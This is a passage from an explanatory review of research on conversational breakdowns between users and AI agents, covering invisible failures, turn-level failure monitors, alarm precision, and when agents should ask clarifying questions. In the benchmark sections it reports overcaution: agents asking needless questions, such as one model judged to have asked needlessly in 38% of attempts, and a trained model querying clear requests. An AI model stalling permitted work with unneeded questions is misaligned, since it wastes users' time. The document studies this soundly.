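Higher agreement does not prove that the labels are more accurate, because models that read the same report can agree more even when the report is wrong. Some of the signals in the report were doubtful, with agreement of 0.49 on factual errors and 0.20 on unstated assumptions. The agreement is also between models. Nobody asked the WildChat users whether they got what they wanted, so some replies that a model labeled as failures may have been good enough for the user.

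#### What the 79% depends on

In the sample, 63% of conversations contain a single user message. A failure in such a conversation is bound to be invisible in the log, because there is no later message in which the user could object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. That figure is the better one for collaboration in which a user stays to steer the assistant, but it still means that a monitor that relies on user complaints will miss about half of the failures.

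Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same ways by having four of them (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answer the original requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the old replies to under 10% for the new ones, but the three most common types of failure stayed the same.

Nearly all of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user ever saw the new replies. The comparison therefore shows that newer models fail less often, but it provides very little evidence about whether today's users notice the failures. The underlying signals suggest one change that matters for collaboration. The labelling models marked 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as answering without clarifying, down from 39.5% of the old replies, but marked 27.9% as giving more than the user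 needed, up from 17.2%. The labelling models agreed poorly on both signals.

### Whether an abrupt exit means failure

The walkaway is the most common type of invisible failure and also the hardest to establish. Few users thank an assistant before they leave. If satisfied and dissatisfied users leave in silence equally often, a detector can't use silence to tell them apart. Potts and Sudhof therefore count an exit as a walkaway only if the user's goal is unresolved and the last reply falls short.

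The hard part is then judging whether the last reply was good enough. When the two models worked from raw conversations, they gave the same answer about walkaways only 49% of the time, for an agreement score of 0.16. With the report of signals, the score rose to 0.81. But one of the signals in that report is that the user abandoned the thread, so both models may have repeated the first stage's conclusion. If many of the users counted as walkaways left satisfied, the 79% is too high.

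When a successful user would take a particular step before leaving, leaving without taking it suggests a breakdown. A caller who hangs up before choosing an appointment has not booked one, so hang-ups are a reasonable measure of failure in BETOLD. A developer who closes a session without saving any of the agent's code probably did not get what they came for. Someone who asks what causes tailbone pain has no such step to take, so their exit doesn't show whether the answer helped.

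Events before and after an exit can also help a detector interpret it. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. In these cases, the user had already said that something was wrong before leaving. If a user starts a new session by rewording a request from the previous half hour, as some did in Shaikh and colleagues' logs, they probably left the earlier session dissatisfied. Without such evidence, a detector should record a silent exit as unknown, not as a failure.

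### Raising the alarm early

A detector that flags a breakdown only after the session has ended is too late to help that user. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how early a detector could reasonably raise an alarm. They used five collections of conversations and agent runs: customer support, appointment booking, attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, tasks with software tools, and household tasks in a simulated world. Three language models read the failed cases from start to finish and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure.

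Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the conversation, depending on the collection. Human ratings of 50 cases showed the same pattern. The trouble itself can start earlier. The shop owner's agent misread "pagination" at the very beginning, but its first messages about editing files would look normal, and the evidence appears only when the owner sees the list.

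Baidya's team built a monitor based on this pattern. After each turn, one predictor estimates from the conversation so far whether it will end in failure. This predictor reacts early but makes many mistakes. A second predictor learns from completed conversations which turns contributed most to the outcome, and uses this to estimate how much each new turn contributes. It reacts later but is more accurate. The monitor combines the two into a single probability of failure, and a separate policy decides whether to raise the alarm or wait for another turn.

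Adding the second predictor raised the best accuracy from about 69% to about 80% on the customer-support and booking conversations, but by only two or three percentage points on the other three collections. An operator can also adjust how much the policy favours accuracy over speed. A service that handles emergencies might accept more false alarms to get an earlier warning, while a busy help desk might prefer to wait.

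The monitor is cheap and fast enough to run at every turn. Baidya and colleagues ran theirs for less than a hundredth of a cent in 0.03 to 0.11 seconds, whereas having GPT-5.2 judge each turn cost one to three cents and took three to four seconds. But the monitor needs past sessions with known outcomes, and may need retraining when the service changes. It also predicts failures of any kind, including those that involve no breakdown. In the charity conversations, for example, a conversation counts as a failure if the person understands the appeal but declines to donate.

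### How many alarms are right

Suppose that breakdowns occur in 5% of turns, about the rate that Tang and colleagues found for coding agents on the command line. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other turns. In 1,000 turns, it would catch 40 of the 50 breakdowns and raise 95 false alarms on the other 950 turns. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

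In general, the share of alarms that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of turns with a breakdown, *h* is the share of breakdowns caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This share depends heavily on *b*. In the English data from the breakdown detection contest, scores published by Ghassel and colleagues imply that more than 60% of replies counted as breakdowns. At that rate, over 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. So a detector can do very well on a test set full of breakdowns, yet most of its alarms can still be false in ordinary use.

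UXBench provides real values for the formula. Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models 1,000 replies that users had reacted to well and 1,000 that users had reacted to badly, and asked the models to sort them into good and bad. All the models leaned towards answering "good". The last column below assumes that 5% of replies are bad.

| Detector | Bad replies caught | False alarms on good replies | Alarms that would be right |
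|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 10.9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 15.0% | 19% |
| A model trained on user feedback | 72.4% | 17.9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11.6% | 0.3% | 67% |

The trained model has the best overall accuracy in the benchmark, at 77.2%, but it raises so many alarms that its share of correct ones is the lowest in this table. DeepSeek V3 is usually right when it raises an alarm but misses nearly nine in ten bad replies. Most replies in real use get no reaction, and the false-alarm rate on those could be higher or lower than on replies that users liked.

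False alarms also add up over a session. If each turn has an independent 10% chance of one, a smooth session of ten turns has a 65% chance of at least one.

These errors matter less to a company that only wants to know how common breakdowns are, because it can correct for them. In the example, the detector raises an alarm on 13.5% of turns. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate and dividing by 70%, the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, gives the true figure of 5%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the assumed rates. If the company believed the false-alarm rate was 12%, it would get about 2%.

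An agent in a live session cannot make such a correction, because it has to respond to each alarm. If it questioned the user every time, it would interrupt needlessly 95 times to catch 40 breakdowns. Its first response should therefore be a quick check that the user does not see, such as rereading the request, comparing the work with it or running a test. In Ghassel and colleagues' design, a false alarm leads only to an extra call to a larger model.

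A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it would confirm 32 correct alarms and about 10 false ones out of the 135, so roughly 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right. However, the two checks together would catch 64% of breakdowns instead of 80%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two models that read the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes. A check that uses different evidence, such as one that opens the order list to see whether it has page numbers, should help more.

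The agent should also give an alarm more weight just after a correction than in a session that has gone smoothly. In Shaikh and colleagues' WildChat data, 30% of attempts to fix a misunderstanding led straight to another. If breakdowns were that common in a stretch of the conversation, about 77% of the first detector's alarms would be right without any second check.

Checking the work also gives the agent something specific to raise with the user, whereas an alarm shows only that something may be wrong. If the agent rereads the request and notices that "pagination" could mean numbered pages, it can ask about that instead of asking whether everything is all right.

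## Deciding whether and when to ask

An agent that has noticed the two meanings of "pagination" can ask the shop owner which one to build, or choose one and start work. Asking interrupts the owner, who may be serving a customer, but a wrong guess wastes the agent's work and some of the owner's time.

### Weighing a question against a guess

A question is worth asking when *p* × *q* × *L* is larger than *c*. *p* is the chance that the agent's current interpretation is wrong, *q* is the chance that the user's answer would correct it, *L* is the loss that the answer would prevent, and *c* is the loss caused by the interruption. Decision theorists call *p* × *q* × *L* the expected value of information.

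Suppose the agent leans towards infinite scroll but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the owner's answer would settle the matter nine times out of ten. The job takes 20 minutes. If the agent builds the wrong thing, the owner also needs 5 minutes to test the list and explain the problem, and the agent needs another 5 to remove the scrolling. Asking takes 2 minutes, including the wait and the owner's lost concentration.

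| When the agent asks | Loss an answer can still prevent | Expected saving | Chance of error at which asking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 30 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 7% |
| After 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 15% |
| After 18 minutes | 7 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 32% |

If the agent waits 10 minutes to ask and its work turns out to be wrong, the answer can't recover the time spent on that work or the time needed to remove it. After 18 minutes, asking takes slightly more time than it is likely to save, so the agent may as well finish and show the owner the result.

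These figures count a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the owner's. If the owner is busy elsewhere and in no hurry, only the 5 minutes of testing and explaining matter. The expected saving is then about 1.4 minutes, so even a question at the start would not be worth asking.

The agent's next step can matter more than how long it has been working. Suppose that in the nineteenth minute it is about to delete old orders to make the list faster, and restoring them would take the owner two working days. A question is then worth asking even if there is only a 1 in 400 chance that the owner wants to keep them.

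The agent can also lower *p* without asking. If it spends a minute looking at the shop's other lists and finds numbered pages on all of them, it can switch to numbered pages with perhaps a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected saving from a question then falls to about 1.4 minutes, so the agent should build them without asking. The best time to ask is therefore often after the agent has investigated but before it has built anything.

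Instead of asking, the agent can announce its assumption and carry on, by saying "I'll load more orders as the customer scrolls, so tell me if you'd prefer numbered pages." Reading this takes the owner a few seconds, but they may not see it in time. If there is a 50% chance that they miss it, asking is still better when the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong. When the agent has only a 10% chance of being wrong, announcing is better, because it saves a net of about 1.3 minutes, compared with 0.7 for asking.

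### Why people let misunderstandings stand

People face a similar choice in conversation and often leave a misunderstanding alone. Elder and Beaver (2022), in *We're running out of fuel*, attribute this to three factors: whether the speakers recognise the misunderstanding, how much trouble it causes them, and how much trouble it would be to repair. They illustrate the factors with recorded and remembered conversations and have not tested them experimentally.

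The paper's title comes from Avianca Flight 52, which crashed on Long Island in January 1990 after circling for an hour above New York's JFK airport. The first officer told the controller that the plane was running out of fuel, and the controller replied "Okay". The first officer believed he had reported the problem, but the controller did not think that lives were in danger because the crew never used the standard words for an emergency. A single question would have exposed the fatal misunderstanding, but neither man asked one because neither knew there was anything to repair.

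An agent in that position would put *p* near zero and not ask. After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that controllers watch for possible emergencies even when a crew uses non-standard wording. The equivalent for an agent is a fixed rule to confirm certain actions, such as deleting records, however sure it is of the user's intention.

In another example, the psychologist Herbert Clark, co-author of the work on grounding, orders English breakfast tea in a café. The server asks, "That was Earl Grey?" and he says "Right", even though he knows it's a mistake, because correcting it would take effort and might embarrass one of them. The shop owner could accept infinite scroll for similar reasons. A question from the agent makes it easier for the owner to object, because choosing between two options takes less effort than explaining what is wrong with a finished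 page.

Asking doesn't help if the question misses the problem. Elder and Beaver describe a customer who wants to buy a television and phones a repair centre by mistake. The operator senses that something is wrong but assumes the customer already owns a television, and asks about its size and whether it is portable. Those questions had a *q* close to zero. An agent that asks the shop owner how many orders to load at each scroll would make the same mistake.

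### Which questions pay off

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from complete instructions to test whether agents ask when a task lacks something they need. The instructions came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). A language model divided each instruction into pieces and rated how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.

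The missing information could concern the goal (whether customers should see numbered pages), a constraint (how many orders fit on a page), an input (which database holds the orders) or context (what the shop means by an "open" order). After removing one or two pieces of information, the researchers had agents attempt each task several times. They called a gap critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the attempts ended differently and at least one succeeded, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. The collection has 285 incomplete tasks.

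In the main experiment, agents attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user that had the missing information. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Test | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved without the tool | Gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 32 points |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 32 points |
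| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 21 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 22 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | −1 point |

Asking often can waste the user's time on one kind of work and improve results on another. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain. A language model reviewed the attempts that included questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked needlessly in 38% of its attempts, compared with 8% to 22% for the other four models tested. But on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 was the only model reported to gain anything from asking, and it finished with the highest score, 91%.

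Agents ask fewer questions when they expect interruptions to be more disruptive to the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and ready to answer, or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions with the available user and 124 with the executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the available user and by 16.7 points with the executive.

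The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points. Each added less than half as much as a question to the executive, which suggests that the model dropped its less useful questions first. It still asked the executive a question about once in every five attempts at tasks with benign gaps, which agents could complete without help.

Whether the extra questions were worth asking depends on *c*, which the experiment did not measure. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but none of these affect a simulated user. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks also had a critical gap by design, far more than in ordinary work, so an agent that asked every time would look much better on them than in a workplace where most requests are clear enough.

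When the researchers in the experiment replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. The gap may be easier to notice when the detail is deleted altogether. The "pagination" request is similar to the vague phrase because it looks complete.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

The invented figures for the order list assume that an answer loses value steadily as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on 84 of Pu and colleagues' tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They supplied the missing information themselves, so the agent did not have to notice the gap or ask about it. They sent a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent normally needed for the complete task. For comparison, agents also attempted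 each task both with full instructions from the start and without ever receiving the missing information. The answers were always correct and took no effort to obtain, so the experiment isolates *L*.

The researchers expected answers about the goal to lose value fastest. In their model, an answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by (1 − *C*), where *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, but fewer steps depend on a particular data source, which the agent can often find by exploring.

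The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over three or four models.

| Test and missing piece | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
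| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 29 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the task, while answers about inputs keep some value until about halfway. The steep fall for goals occurs only on MCP-Atlas, where it is based on 18 combinations of task and model. Agents solved 14 of the 18 when told the goal 10% of the way through, 9 when told at 30%, and 8 when told at 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal helped a great deal even at 90%. On TheAgentCompany, agents did so badly even with full instructions that timing could make little difference.

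The paper's results do not support the abstract's further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints were all better than no answer. The clearest case of harm is on MCP-Atlas, where 25% of tasks succeeded when an answer about inputs came 90% of the way through, compared with 33% with no answer. That gap is about two combinations out of 28. Elsewhere the paper reports that the benefit declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

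The difference between the tests may depend on how easily the agent can undo its work. The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo any of its actions, but a coding agent can usually rewrite a file. In one MCP-Atlas task, by contrast, the user wanted data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and the agents assumed JSON when the user meant CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

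A late answer can also lead to clumsy repairs. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, some rescaled what they had already written and introduced rounding errors.

MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after the first or second one, and the window for asking was shorter than the percentages may make it seem. This supports having the shop's agent settle which kind of pagination to use before it edits anything. It doesn't show that an agent with a 500-action job can wait 50 actions before asking about the goal.

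In another 300 sessions, on tasks from TheAgentCompany, three models could decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the instructions warned that critical information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues say the questions about goals came too late, but that judgment relies on the other tests, because on TheAgentCompany even an early answer about the goal did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often did not guarantee success, although the models differ in many other ways.

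### How often agents ask in real work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a separate sample of 500,000 turns, Claude classified why it had stopped.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
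| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, but offering a choice between approaches can also expose a misreading. If the shop's agent had offered a choice between scrolling and numbered pages, the owner would have seen the problem at once. Asking for a password, however, doesn't show whether the agent and user agree on the task.

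Anthropic takes the fact that Claude stops to ask more often on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent shows the user a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops. An agent that asked at random would also ask more on hard tasks, because they tend to be longer and give it more chances to ask.

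Baumann and colleagues found that in SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, found that Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted. Since Anthropic reports interruptions in about 5% of turns for newer users and 9% for experienced ones, Claude probably stopped to ask in well over 3% of turns in Anthropic's data.

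Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not explain it. The most likely reason is that the two studies count different things. SWE-chat's example of a stop is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that gives the user structured options. Anthropic had Claude read the session and judge why the agent had stopped. If an agent ends its reply with "Should I use numbered pages?" in ordinary text, Anthropic's method would count the question, but a count of tool calls would miss it. The studies also cover different developers, since SWE-chat includes only people who publish their sessions, but neither study tests these explanations.

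The studies agree more about when agents ask. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write or change code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted them to explain or test it. Misreading a request usually does more harm when the agent is changing code than when it is explaining it.

Users push back in nearly half of all turns, but much of that pushback has causes that a question would not remove, so a 3% rate of asking may not be too low. Tang and colleagues found about one visible breakdown per 20 turns on the command line, and an underspecified instruction contributed to about 15% of breakdowns overall. If that share holds on the command line, underspecified instructions contribute to a visible breakdown in fewer than 1% of turns. Agents could prevent some of these breakdowns by asking different questions rather than more questions.

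Most turns are also too short to justify a question. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data lasts about 45 seconds. If the user needs another 2 minutes to spot and correct a mistake, a wrong guess wastes less than 3 minutes. At a 30% chance of error, guessing wastes about 50 seconds on average, which is less than the same 2-minute interruption as before, so the agent should guess and show the result.

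However, some turns run for more than 45 minutes, and a question at the start of one could save far more time. The calculation for short turns also assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. If the owner learns about the scrolling from the bookkeeper a week later, the mistake wastes much more than 3 minutes, however quickly the agent made it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' written guidance favours asking in uncertain cases but leaves the model to judge when a case is uncertain enough. In a post on building trustworthy agents, Anthropic quotes the constitution it uses to train Claude, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. The company also trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing in them.

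OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version, since revised, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). It says the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This guidance emphasizes the action over the wording of the request. If the assistant were going to move the files into a folder instead, the request would be just as vague, but the user could undo the move in seconds, so the assistant would have little reason to ask.

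According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

The same Anthropic post argues against asking too often. An agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Users who are repeatedly asked for approval sometimes stop paying attention, so each extra question can make the next answer less reliable. The post separates gaps the agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The shop's agent can count the orders itself, but it can't tell whether the owner pictured numbered pages unless the shop's other pages give a clue.

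Reviewing one plan can save time even when asking about each small ambiguity would not. Suppose a job contains ten ambiguities, each with a 5% chance of a misreading that would waste 10 minutes. Ten separate questions, at 2 minutes each, would take 20 minutes and save about 4.5 on average. Plan Mode replaces them with one interruption. If the owner can check the whole plan in 3 minutes and spots nine out of ten misreadings, the check saves more time than it takes. A plan that only mentions "pagination" would not help, because the owner would approve it and still get infinite scroll they didn't want.

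## Finding out what the user wants

Suppose the shop owner's agent decides to ask about "pagination". The word could mean four things here: numbered pages, plain "previous" and "next" links, a "load more" button, or infinite scroll. The agent could ask whether the owner means a particular one, list all four, ask what the owner has in mind, or show a sketch. These approaches differ in how much the agent can learn and how much work the owner has to do.

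### Information gain

Information gain is how much an answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possible readings of the request and *p* is the probability of each. Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single one out. The agent can't know the answer in advance, so it compares questions by their expected gain, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

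Suppose the agent asks whether customers should see one batch of orders at a time or a single list that grows. Either answer leaves two of the four readings and cuts the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. If the agent asks "Do you want numbered pages?" instead, there is a 1 in 4 chance of a yes, which leaves one reading. A no leaves three readings and 1.58 bits. The average entropy left is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81 bits. An agent that keeps halving the set of readings always needs two questions, while one that tries the readings one by one needs 2.25 on average.

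A question that halves the number of options is not always the best one to ask. If the agent thinks numbered pages are 70% likely and each of the three alternatives 10%, it expects to gain 0.88 bits by asking "Do you want numbered pages?" but only 0.72 by asking the question about batches.

Information gain also doesn't measure how much a wrong guess would matter. If the owner is equally likely to want blue or grey page links, asking about the colour gains one bit, even though a wrong guess would take seconds to fix.

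### Questions the user cannot answer

These calculations hold only if the user understands the question and knows the answer. "Should each request replace the rows or append to them?" divides the four readings as the question about batches does, but in a programmer's terms. Suppose the owner understands it half the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. The answer is then right 75% of the time, and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.19. The plain question about numbered pages would be far better. Adding "not sure" as an option to the technical question would raise its gain to 0.5 bits, because the agent could then tell a real answer from a guess.

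A user can also understand a question but not have a settled answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that people sometimes start a conversation with an imprecise idea of what they need. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a participant in an experiment about which email addresses a program should accept. The participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". An agent that asked this person for the rule would have received a clear answer, but a program built from that answer would have rejected the ".edu" address.

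### Forms of question

| Form | What the agent might write | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How should customers get to older orders?" | Working out what matters and putting it into words |
| Choice between options | "Numbered pages, or a list that grows as customers scroll?" | Reading and comparing the options, and objecting if none fits |
| Stated assumption | "I'll build numbered pages unless you'd rather have something else" | A few seconds of reading, but only if the user notices it in time |
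| Draft or plan | A sketch of the order list with page links at the foot | Studying the draft and spotting what is wrong or missing |
| Tracing dialogue | "I chose scrolling because I assumed customers only look at recent orders. Is that wrong?" | Several exchanges about the agent's reasoning |

Li and colleagues compared some of these forms in an early experiment with 388 people. GPT-4 spent five minutes asking each person about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses are valid. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. It then predicted the person's decisions on new cases. In other groups, people wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

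Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. People also generally found judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing the paragraph. Open questions worked well for articles, perhaps because people find it easy to talk about their hobbies. For email addresses, only the invented examples gave significantly better predictions than asking nothing. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The difference between subjects is still plausible, since few people have a rule for email addresses in mind but most can say whether a particular address looks right.

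A draft works in a similar way, since the owner can recognise the right order list without being able to describe it. But the owner can only judge what the draft shows, and a sketch of page 1 would not show that the link to page 7 will lead to different orders next week.

#### A side effect of being asked

Choosing between options takes little effort, but it may make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options that came with a benefit and a drawback. Everyone received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, an answer might recommend a professional installer, as the person wished, but miss the one-week deadline.

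People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted faulty answers more often when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

The answers these people received also matched their stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer. Either way, an owner who has just chosen numbered pages may be less likely to notice that the search filters have disappeared. The agent should check the owner's other requirements itself rather than assume they are met because the owner is satisfied.

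#### Tracing the mistaken belief

When an agent has done the wrong thing, it can try to find out which of its beliefs was responsible. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) presents a dialogue for this purpose. In its example, an agent that encourages healthy habits recommends a run, and the user refuses because it is raining. The right correction depends on whether the agent didn't know about the rain, didn't know that this user avoids running in the rain where possible, or didn't know that this user never runs in it.

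The agent first states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its recommendation, and the user picks the part that is wrong. If that part follows from facts the agent treats as certain, the agent shows the smallest set of those facts that leads to it, and the user removes the false one. If it was only an assumption, the agent asks what the user would prefer.

Suppose the user says yoga. If the agent considered yoga but ranked it below running, it shows the ranking and the user can change it. If a condition for recommending yoga was not met, the agent names the condition and the user can supply it. If known facts rule yoga out, the agent shows those facts and the tracing continues from there. If the agent has no rule that leads to yoga, it asks when yoga would be suitable and adds a rule.

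Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue with users, who would have to follow several steps of reasoning to correct one recommendation. The dialogue also needs an agent that reasons with an explicit set of facts and rules, and a language model has no such set to inspect. A language model can write that it assumed customers only look at recent orders, but this assumption may not be why it built infinite scroll. Stating the assumption may still help, because the owner can correct it if it is false, whether or not it caused the mistake.

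### Why single ratings reward guessing

Assistants seldom ask questions in any of these forms, and Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge individual replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they favour more likely. A rater comparing two replies to "add pagination" might see finished code in one and a question in the other. The code looks more helpful, and the rater never sees the owner's disappointment with it. The benefit of the question appears only in a later reply, which is rated separately.

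The CollabLLM paper gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. One reply gives complete code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes punctuation and common words, which the user did not ask for. In the other, the assistant asks how the user wants to split the text, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is installed. A model that rates helpfulness rates the first reply higher. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, because the code in the first is wrong and there is no code in the second.

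### Rewards that look ahead

Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for the conversation that follows from it:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply.
2. Another language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation with the assistant for up to *w* further turns.
3. The training software scores the whole conversation. It adds points for how closely the final result matches the goal and for how engaging a third model finds the exchange, and subtracts points for length.
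4. The average score over several such continuations becomes the reward for the candidate reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In the NLTK example, the question earns a much higher reward than the code when *w* is 2 or 3, because the simulated user has time to answer and the assistant has time to use the answer. Simulating two turns gave the best balance between better results and the computing required.

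One study trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several ways. Working with a simulated user, the version trained on its own new conversations solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The original model solved 11.0%, or 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. With instructions alone, it often asked unnecessary questions.

Training did not remove that problem. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the original model would choose correctly between asking and answering 83% of the time, and the trained model only 70%. The trained model might still be more useful, because a wrong guess can do much more harm than a needless question.

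Unlike much of this research, the study also tested the trained assistant with people. The 201 paid participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

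These results favour asking questions, but the study's design also favoured it. Participants began with only a rough idea and had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could accept a good first draft and stop. They also rated the quality of their own documents. Such ratings call for caution, because in Zheng and colleagues' experiment questions raised satisfaction even when the answers were faulty.

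### Rewarding the information itself

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask clarifying questions, rewarding each question for the information its answer revealed. The model assists AI customer-service agents in τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays shoppers and airline passengers. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, the small model reads the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

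Computing the true expected information gain would mean averaging over every goal the customer might have and every answer they might give. The researchers avoid this by using the customer's actual goal, which the test supplies. They measure how much more probable the small model finds a written description of that goal after the question and answer:

reward = [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)] / *L*

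Dividing by *L*, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the description, stops long goals from dominating. If the model asks nothing, the probability doesn't change and the reward is zero. An irrelevant exchange can make the goal seem less probable, which makes the reward negative, so the model can learn when not to ask. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 within 200 training steps, which corresponds to each token of the true goal becoming about 16% more probable.

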